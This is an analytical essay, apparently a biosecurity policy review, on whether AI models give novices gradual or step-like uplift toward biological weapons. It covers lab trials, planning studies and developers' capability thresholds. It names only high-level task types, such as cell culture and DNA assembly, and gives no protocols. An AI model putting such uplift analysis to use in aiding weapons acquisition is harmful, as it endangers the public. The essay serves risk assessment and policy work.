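Researchers do not agree on what "tacit knowledge" covers, and Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, called it a "somewhat slippery concept". Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a SecureBio essay from October 2026, divide it into three kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down, or already has, but that is hard to find in practice. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise. In a restaurant, a cook's trick for rescuing a sauce is weak tacit knowledge, the feel of properly kneaded dough is somatic, and the staff's way of serving forty dinners at once is communal.

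A language model can most easily supply the weak kind, because people can put it into words. But Jia and her co-authors think it is more useful to ask how long each skill takes to learn. They arrange laboratory skills along a spectrum from routine work to expert judgement.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
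| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that treating hands-on laboratory skill as a single barrier makes it look higher than it is. They accept that expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices but say the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can learn those skills, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international biological engineering competition each year, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. They add that training material is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

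Most of those graduates and students had teachers and a working laboratory, so the numbers are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret. The argument also depends heavily on the claim that basic skills are enough, since a single stage that required expert judgement would be a sharp barrier.

If people can learn basic laboratory skills without AI, models can do little more than speed up the learning. A lower skill barrier increases the overall danger, but not necessarily the uplift from models. That uplift is more likely to come from intermediate skills, where a novice would otherwise need a colleague to explain what went wrong. Revill and Jefferson thought that information technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge by 2014, well before chatbots could help.

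### The case that skill does not break down so neatly

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that analysts often reduce tacit knowledge to tips that someone could write down. A scientist may do something essential to an experiment without being aware of it, and a colleague working alongside them may pick it up without either of them noticing. A team also has knowledge that no member fully possesses, which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's habits and division of work affect results too.

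Her main doubts about models are that novices know too little to tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't give them the skill to carry out the work or adjust it to local equipment and conditions. Olvera likewise argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill, including a trained sense of how things should look and feel, comes from hands-on mentorship.

This is a strong argument against expecting a chatbot to pass on everything an expert knows, but a weaker argument that novices need all of that knowledge. People can rediscover some unwritten skills through trial and error, and how long that takes depends on the task. The Soviet teams that struggled for years were trying to mass-produce weapons, while Jia and her co-authors are writing about producing a pathogen with basic laboratory skills, so both accounts could be right about their own projects.

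### The trial of 153 novices

The best evidence comes from the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, without AI summaries in search results.

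Each participant worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no technical instruction. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that contained irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

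The trial had five tasks. Three formed the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the trial used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for all five tasks in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
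| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without them completed the core sequence. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

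The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. The model group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. It also had a higher success rate, but if models made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would appear about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% limit. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the model group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group, and the corresponding chance was 2.5%. But leaving out people who dropped out can bias a comparison, and because the study included several tasks, a difference on one of them could have appeared by luck.

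Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had specified in advance.

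### How both views can claim the result

Supporters of the threshold view can point to the last row of the table. Participants with models completed the sequence no more often than the internet group, even though they had eight weeks to use the models, and models of the same generation had greatly improved novices' answers to written questions. In percentage points, models helped most with cell culture, which more than half of the internet group could manage anyway. On the harder tasks, the difference was at most about six points. We would expect these results if a hard step limited completion and models could not yet get people past it.

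Supporters of the gradual view can point to progress through the tasks. Hong and his co-authors split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group than of the control group completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA. If reaching a later step makes eventual success more likely, a longer trial might have turned this progress into more completed tasks.

The 21 of 22 steps that went the same way are weaker evidence than they sound, because the steps are not independent. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead can carry through the whole task. A few capable people in one group could also raise its numbers across several tasks. The researchers' analysis, which accounts for the order of the steps, gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

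The completions show signs of this clustering. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt to produce the virus. If success at producing the virus had been unrelated to success at assembling DNA, we would expect about two people in each group to complete all three core tasks, but four did in one group and five in the other. These counts are tiny, but they fit the earlier point about shared causes of failure, since a person who is careful or quick to learn is likely to do well at every task.

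The baseline results favour a spectrum over a sharp barrier. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices working without language models taught themselves to do it within eight weeks. So few people passed the warm-up task at first that the researchers introduced an easier standard on the second day to let participants move on, but by the end nearly four-fifths of each group had met the original standard.

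The participants' opinions of the models give some support to the other side. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because video shows manual techniques better than text does. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with models came to think the models helped them less, while the people without models became more convinced they were missing out.

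The amount of text that participants exchanged with models also did not predict their success at cell culture. AISI, by contrast, reports that in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices succeeded at difficult tasks with a model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. We can't infer from either result what would happen if everyone used models more, because a diligent person may both ask more questions and do better work, while someone who is stuck may ask more questions because the work is going badly.

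### How large the trial would have needed to be

The trial was too small to settle whether models raised the completion rate. To plan a comparison between two success rates, researchers can estimate the number of people they need with this formula:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. The number 7.85 comes from the common choices of an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's statistical power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 432 people per group. A slightly more exact version gives about 435, compared with the 77 and 76 in the trial.

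The table applies the more exact version to several possible effects.

| Success without models | Success with models | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | About 70 |
| 12% | 27% | About 110 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 10% | About 435 |
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |

The trial's designers had assumed the rates in the top row, so their groups of about 75 were reasonable at the time. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and so needs fewer people, but even that would require at least 340 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. The bottom row corresponds to the pooled estimate of 1.4. If that estimate also applied to the whole core sequence, detecting it reliably would require a trial almost thirty times as large.

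Hong and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion after the trial. They calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

The study was still large enough to rule out what many people had expected. Before the results came out, the median forecaster in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. If the true rate for the model group were 27%, about 21 of its 77 people should have finished, and a result as low as four would be extremely unlikely.

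Virologists were the furthest off, with median predictions of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. It is a little surprising that the specialists, who know the work best, expected it to be so much easier for novices than it was. They may have forgotten how hard it was to learn, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

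The low completion rate also makes it hard to test the claim in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The trial is evidence against models of that period being able to do this reliably for an average novice in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about the rare person who would keep going for a year. Real attackers would also face work that the trial left out, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the stages into one project.

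### Bad advice as well as inexperienced hands

A reanalysis in November 2026 changed the most natural explanation of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models. They focused on DNA assembly, the one task at which the model group did slightly worse.

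Participants in this task had to choose the right materials and a suitable method before doing any hands-on work. They could make both decisions at a computer, so models might have helped a great deal with this part.

| Stage reached in the model group | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
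| Succeeded | 12 |

According to the notebooks, only 29 of the 60 people had a final plan that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several options, with the right ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of those 56 succeeded, the original count made it look as if most people had a sound plan and failed at the lab work.

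Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used the wrong materials or method, and 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out. Poor hands-on skill probably explains the failures in the last group. It can't fully explain the other 48, who would have failed even with an expert's manual skill.

The conversations suggest that models caused many of the planning mistakes. Rodriguez et al. found that models often gave incorrect advice, and Hong et al. had already noticed that people with models requested materials sooner but were no more likely to request the right ones. The counts alone don't show how many mistakes came from models and how many from users, because some participants may have described the problem badly or ignored a correct answer. The internet group had no model and also succeeded only 18% of the time, so planning was probably hard for everyone.

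Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues say the true success rate for the hands-on stage could be "as high as" this, because the people who planned badly might also have been worse at lab work. Someone who can spot a model's mistake may well be more careful in other ways.

The counting method could also inflate the figure. The researchers classified people by their last attempt, so someone who began with the right plan, failed through clumsiness and then switched to a wrong plan would count as a planning failure and be excluded from the 29, while everyone who succeeded is included. For both reasons, 41% is better read as an upper estimate of what this group could have done by hand with a correct plan.

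Even so, it gives a rough limit on what better planning advice might have achieved. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The success rate for the whole group would have risen from 16% to 32%. That would be a large improvement from correcting one kind of mistake, but most people would still have failed at this task, and the core sequence required completing two other tasks as well.

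Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could reasonably cite this finding to support her argument that novices cannot recognise a model's errors, since many of these novices seem to have acted on them. But a barrier caused by bad advice, unlike one caused by a lack of hands-on skill, falls as soon as the advice improves. Rodriguez and his co-authors report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes made by the mid-2025 models. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better.

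The second improvement may matter as much as the first. In Esvelt's experiment, only someone who already knew what to ask got good answers, and removing that limit could cause a fairly sudden rise in success at the planning stage. Success in the whole project might not rise as suddenly, because people who plan correctly would still have to get through the hands-on stage, where at least 17 of the 29 failed. Nobody has yet shown what happens when novices follow these newer models' advice in a laboratory.

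### A pilot with ten people

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States suggested more benefit from using models, but its size makes the results very uncertain. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no experience of this kind of work to carry out a harmless three-day procedure. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone.

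Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If the model had no effect, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would appear about one time in four. Experts helped participants who were stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

The gap shrank once people could try again, as probability would predict. A model that prevents early mistakes may look much more useful when each person gets one attempt than when everyone gets several. Hong and his co-authors allowed unlimited attempts, so some of the models' benefit in their trial may have appeared as time saved.

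In the pilot, the model's instructions also did not always match the equipment. An earlier version with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with the text-based model, though users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and his colleagues concluded that tests of statistical significance make little sense for studies like this because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer detailed records of what happens at each stage. They are right that ten people can't support a firm conclusion, but random assignment in a large enough trial deals with much of that variation. The reanalysis supports their approach better than the pilot does, because the notebooks and conversations showed why people had failed and the overall success rates did not.

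They also recommend letting participants start each stage even if they failed the one before. This would help distinguish a hard stage from a run of chance failures across several stages. If nearly everyone fails at the same stage, including people who start it with everything they need, that stage is probably a bottleneck.

### Experts and newer models

There appears to be no published laboratory trial of uplift among trained biologists, or among novices using the models of late 2026. Active Site plans to repeat its trial and has suggested extending the method to doctoral students. In an essay for METR (2026), Righetti, who helped run the novice trial, warns that studies of experts will be much harder to organise. Experts are difficult to recruit, and the quality of original research is harder to judge than the completion of a standard task.

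This gap matters because trained biologists may lack different things from novices and are better at spotting bad advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that models may help experts diagnose problems, but notes that the experts would still have to test the suggestions in a laboratory.

Righetti also thinks trials like his may underestimate how much models can help people outside them, because users take time to learn and other people may later build tools that make a model more useful. In his trial, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture to ask about a problem. However, forecasters who had seen the results expected slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size would probably not detect changes that small. The forecasters also made these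 predictions before the reanalysis showed how many of the failures began with a bad plan.

Most of the available evidence on the newest models comes from tests that involve no hands-on work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that require models to interpret raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. It reports that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas. These tasks are near the middle of SecureBio's spectrum, where a worker has to recognise what went wrong.

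*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests something nearer the expert end. The test contains 20 decisions from real laboratory records and is different from the LAB-Bench in the novice study. For each decision, a model is given the evidence available at the time and must choose the next experiment. Biologists checked every task, and the scores depend on how closely the model's choice matches the laboratory's actual decision.

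GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while three other models scored between 18% and 30%. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. A low score doesn't always mean a bad decision, because the laboratory's own choice may not have been the only sensible one. But the pattern fits the spectrum, because the models were better at routine interpretation than at the judgement that people take years to develop.

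Reilly and colleagues also found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that a model had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could easily supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not, so for now this kind of help may go mainly to people who already have some expertise.

Working scientists seem to have had a similar experience with laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere. These researchers have training, equipment and colleagues to ask, so their difficulty is unlikely to come from a lack of basic skill.

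## How developers set thresholds and what their tests can tell

The trial of 153 novices ran for eight weeks, and developers had released stronger models before the results came out. Developers have to decide much sooner than that whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. Most of the large developers use capability thresholds to decide, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will take more precautions. The danger might jump at a threshold, or it might rise steadily, and developers set the threshold only because they have to act at some point.

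Developers' use of capability thresholds is not evidence that uplift rises in steps. A threshold can be useful even when risk rises continuously. The risk of a fatal crash doesn't jump at 70 miles an hour, but a fixed speed limit lets drivers know how fast they can go and police know when to stop them.

### The reasoning behind if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, when language models did little more than chat. It wanted to prepare for dangers that did not exist yet but might appear quickly, so it made conditional promises. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. People can agree on such a plan even if they disagree about when a model will reach that level.

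In February 2026, Anthropic said it had wanted the thresholds to force its own staff to build safeguards in time and to encourage other companies to adopt similar policies. Any clear threshold could do both. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. Crossing one is much more persuasive if the danger really rises in a step there, because a sudden new danger is easier to point to than a slight increase in an existing one.

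If-then commitments also need some warning before a model crosses the threshold. Under Anthropic's original policy, its tests were supposed to leave a buffer, so that a model that passed would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. It considered the risk minimal for now because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale", but said it might need numerical predictions later. The buffer therefore depended on gradual progress, because if an ability can appear within one generation, a model can pass its tests comfortably and its successor can be well above the threshold.

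Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer that month because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. In 2026 it also stopped listing the exact safeguards that future capability levels would require. It now recommends that developers present a strong argument that their models are safe at each threshold, but says it cannot promise to meet all its recommendations if its competitors do not.

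### What the current thresholds describe

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the known-weapons threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Help can be more or less significant, so CB-1 is a cutoff in a gradual increase unless something else makes the help increase suddenly.

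The novel-weapons threshold, CB-2, is much closer to a hard step. A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The threshold applies the missing-input argument as policy and, like that argument, leaves open how suddenly models will become good enough to replace that expertise.

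For this comparison, Anthropic imagines a world with only the AI models of 2023. The fixed date avoids the problem, described in the first section, of comparing each model only with the one before it.

Other developers' thresholds are also mostly matters of degree. In a comparison of company frameworks, Gupta and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2025 framework refers to help for "novice actors", while Google DeepMind's refers to "medium resourced" ones. Neither description identifies a capability level at which the danger would jump. Gupta and colleagues also found that only Amazon's threshold requires a model to help people produce and deploy a weapon "reliably". A model that helped one novice in twenty carry out an attack might therefore count as dangerous under OpenAI's wording but not under Amazon's.

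### Claude Opus 4's planning trial

In May 2025, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4 needed the safeguards for its known-weapons threshold, which at the time also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

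The controls scored 25% on average and the people with Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 percentage points. Anthropic calculated the ratio of the second score to the first as 2.53. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, scored 42%, a ratio of 1.70. Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk.

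The trial had too few participants to show whether the model's true ratio was above or below 2.8. The ratio could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 5 if the margins are 95% confidence intervals, or from about 1.8 to 4 if they are standard deviations between participants.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, because a small change in a low baseline changes the ratio a lot. The table keeps the score with Opus 4 at 63% and varies the controls' score within its margin of error.

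| Controls' score | Ratio with Opus 4 at 63% | Gain in percentage points | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 5.3 | 51 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 43 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 38 | 4.0 |
| 38% | 1.7 | 25 | 2.6 |

Opus 4 would have been exactly at the 2.8 threshold if the control group had averaged 22.5%. In a group of nine, one person scoring about 23 points lower would have brought the average down to that level.

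The last column shows a more basic problem, which is that the threshold can be impossible to reach. Epoch AI pointed out that with a baseline of 25%, a ratio of 5, Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk, would require a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 4, even if every participant writes a perfect plan. With controls at 38%, perfect plans would have given a ratio below 2.8, which counted as acceptable.

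Anthropic gave "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more as an alternative sign of significant risk. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible from a baseline of 25%. If it means a score of 80%, that is 3.2 times the baseline, which a model could reach.

The gain in percentage points is easier to interpret. If the margins are 95% intervals, Opus 4 raised scores by 20 to 56 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that the model helped people write better plans, though it can't reliably show whether the model had crossed a threshold.

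Better plans are still far from completed attacks. Every participant, with or without a model, made at least one critical failure. If one critical failure makes a plan fail, the success rate was zero in every group, and so was the uplift. But zero successes among nine people is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%, so pass/fail scoring could not have settled the question either.

Anthropic did not rely on this trial alone, and its other tests pointed in different directions.

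| Test | Anthropic's reference line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable at 2.8 or below, significant risk at 5 or above | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| First long virology task | Reassuring below 50%, concerning above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matching experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 scored above the threshold for concern on one test, between the thresholds on another and far below the threshold on the knowledge questions, where older Claude models had scored 18. Biosecurity specialists who questioned the model found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

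Anthropic concluded that the planning result was too close to its reference line to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It applied them to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. In its announcement, Anthropic stressed that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards and might remove them if further tests showed they were not needed. It wanted to develop and test them before they became necessary.

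That decision was sensible given the evidence, and Epoch AI largely agreed with it. But a ratio of 2.53 was on the acceptable side of Anthropic's own threshold, so the company was judging how close was too close. We would expect such a judgement if uplift rises continuously, or if the tests are too imprecise to find a step.

### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it could not tell whether they had passed it. In biology, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial it had supported did not settle which it was.

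Quick tests produce this kind of ambiguity because they are better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. Epoch AI explains that a model that does badly on biology questions probably adds little risk, while one that does well may or may not be useful to an attacker. In mid-2025, it estimated that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

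If uplift rises gradually, we would expect a zone of ambiguity. Suppose a perfect trial showed that successive models raised novices' success rate from 2% to 4%, 7% and 11%. Everyone could agree on these numbers and still disagree about which model first gave "significant" help. More accurate tests would not end the disagreement, because it would be about how much help counts as significant.

But a real step could produce the same experience. Suppose uplift follows the true jump from the first section, which occurs at a capability of 60 on the invented scale, and tests estimate capability with a standard error of 8 points. The table shows how confident a developer with no other evidence should be that a model is past the step.

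| Estimated capability | Probability that the model is past the step |
|---|---|
| 44 | 2% |
| 52 | 16% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 68 | 84% |
| 76 | 98% |

The developer's confidence that a model is dangerous rises smoothly even though the danger itself rises in a step. Several generations of models could fall in the range where the developer is unsure, and it would not know which one had crossed the step. In practice it also would not know at what level of capability the step occurs, which would widen that range.

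Better tests would help separate the two explanations. If there is a real step, more accurate measurements should narrow the zone until a developer can say which model crossed the step. If uplift rises gradually, the zone will remain until someone decides how much uplift is too much. Anthropic attributes its difficulty to the immature science of testing, which is probably part of the explanation. But its known-weapons threshold would be hard to apply even with perfect tests, because "significantly" has no natural cut-off.

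The ambiguity also matters politically, because a threshold that works quite well inside a company can fail to persuade anyone outside it. Anthropic responded by applying safeguards as a precaution, but it admits that its uncertainty left it with a weak case when it asked others to act.

### Two thresholds, two answers at Amazon

Much of the problem in the Opus 4 trial was that its groups were small. Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger planning study at Amazon, with 527 participants who had little or no relevant training. In each of four domains, one group wrote plans with a search engine and another wrote plans with an unreleased model. A third group wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. This let the researchers separate help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved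 the model.

The researchers set their criteria in advance. They would confirm material uplift only if both new and revised plans improved by at least 10% of the scale on some measure, and both improvements were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The model would cross a separate threshold, for expert-level instruction, if experts rated at least 10% of the assisted plans as equivalent to the teaching of an experienced PhD.

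| Domain | Assisted plans with an expert-level rating | Material uplift confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model crossed the threshold for expert-level instruction in all four domains but the threshold for material uplift in only one. The expert-level shares for the chemical and radiological domains are almost identical, but the conclusions about uplift are opposite. This can happen because an expert-level rating describes the quality of an assisted plan, not how much the model improved it.

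A company that had promised to act when its model gave expert-level instruction would have had to act in every domain, but in only one if it had promised to act on material uplift. So even if the real danger rises in a step, the choice of measure can determine whether a developer reports that a model has crossed it.

The "no" entries are also weaker evidence than they appear to be. In the chemical domain, the model nearly met the threshold for improving the non-scientific parts of existing plans. Requiring improvement in both new and revised plans protects against false alarms, but a model could be very useful for one kind of planning and still not qualify. The 10% minimum is a cutoff chosen on a continuous scale, much like the 10-point gain in laboratory success in Righetti's example.

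A third threshold, for reliability, shows how much a result can depend on where researchers set the bar. Experts estimated the chance that each assisted plan would lead to the delivery of a weapon, and the researchers compared the average in each domain with the share of past plots that had led to the use of a weapon. Radiological plans averaged 23% and passed easily, because the share for known radiological plots was only 7% (3 of 42). Chemical plans averaged 11% and failed, because the share for chemical plots was 55%. Both would have passed a single bar of 10%. The historical comparison makes some sense as a measure of what attackers can usually do, but setting a lower bar where attackers usually fail doesn't mean that the danger jumps when plans pass it.

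Earlier planning trials found less uplift. Gupta and colleagues report that a RAND study with 15 teams and models from summer 2023 found no significant difference, and that an OpenAI trial with 100 people and GPT-4 found mild uplift at most. This order is consistent with a gradual rise in uplift, but the studies used different participants, tasks and grading, so their results cannot be plotted on one curve.

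After the study, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the radiological problem and strengthened its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. That result applies to the model with its safeguards, and the underlying capability may remain.

### The biology decisions of 2026

Anthropic's judgements about known weapons became firmer over time. In May 2025, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. In June 2026, it said it would treat Claude Mythos 5 as having reached it, and it did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In its September summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the model able to give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background.

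The change from "treat" to "judge" may just reflect drafting. But sixteen months passed between the first precaution and that statement, and Anthropic did not identify any one release as crossing the threshold. A gradual rise in help with known weapons would explain this more easily than a step would, though a step may have gone undetected.

It now also seems to be getting harder to judge whether a model has crossed the novel-weapons threshold. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So in Anthropic's view, a model can provide significant uplift before it replaces the scarce specialist. A defender of the threshold view could reply that such help still produces no new weapon if the specialist's part of the work remains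 unfinished.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and again in November about Claude Mythos 5.2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that the September decision rested mostly on the model's failure to show human testers strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. These are sensible things to test if scarce expertise is the barrier, but the results depend heavily on the testers' skill and effort.

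The essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that when a policy has only one final threshold, any missing piece is a reason to conclude that a model has not crossed it. A model with nine of ten necessary abilities could be classified the same way as a model with two. The essay proposes intermediate levels, with triggers that developers choose in advance, so that partial evidence leads to more precautions and a developer has to justify doing nothing.

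Intermediate levels would work well if uplift rose gradually, because they divide one large decision into several smaller ones. They would also help if uplift followed a steep S-curve, as long as the tests measured progress at separate stages. They would help much less if a model gained an essential ability all at once.

In *Claude Opus 4.6* (February 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision about the model's safeguards but warned that the company's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), he agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold but doubted that tests for that threshold would detect a step change in advance.

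The Zero Energy results give some support to this doubt, since nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggested that the next generation would solve the range. Sol's partial success on Irregular's long attack scenarios would have been a more useful warning, but evaluators could not have used it to predict which tasks the next model would solve.

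## What older and smaller models add for the hardest goals

People can still use many older models, whatever a developer decides about its newest one. The threshold view implies that these older models are practically useless for the hardest goals, while the gradual view implies that they already enable some people to succeed. A success ratio often can't show which view is right, because an older model may multiply the chance of success by about the same amount under either view.

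### An older model with and without a hard step

The table describes a hypothetical attack with ten independent stages. People pass each stage 60% of the time without a language model, 70% with an older model and 90% with a newer one. The middle column gives the number of completions the chain formula predicts. In the last column, one stage is a hard step that people pass only 1% of the time without the newer model.

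| | Completions per 1,000 attempts, ten similar stages | Completions per 1,000 attempts, one hard step |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 6 | 0.1 |
| Older model | 28 | 0.4 |
| Newer model | 349 | 349 |

The older model multiplies the success rate by 4.7 in the first case and by 4 in the second. But it adds 22 successes per 1,000 attempts in the first case and only 0.3 in the second, or about one extra success per 3,300 attempts. A gain that small matters only for crimes that people attempt very often.

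The older model does help people who can get past the hard step by themselves, though it is nearly useless to those who can't. Someone with the right professional training might pass that step 90% of the time. They would complete about 9 attempts in 1,000 alone and 36 with the older model.

The trial of 153 novices provides a rough check on what older models add, because its mid-2025 models are now old. Its confidence interval counts against a four- or fivefold increase for novices like those in the trial. The trial provides little evidence about the models anyone can download today, since the best of those are comparable to closed models released in 2026.

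### How a model can improve after its release

An older model can become more useful even if no newer version is released. Researchers have several methods for getting the best performance out of a model, a process they call *elicitation*.

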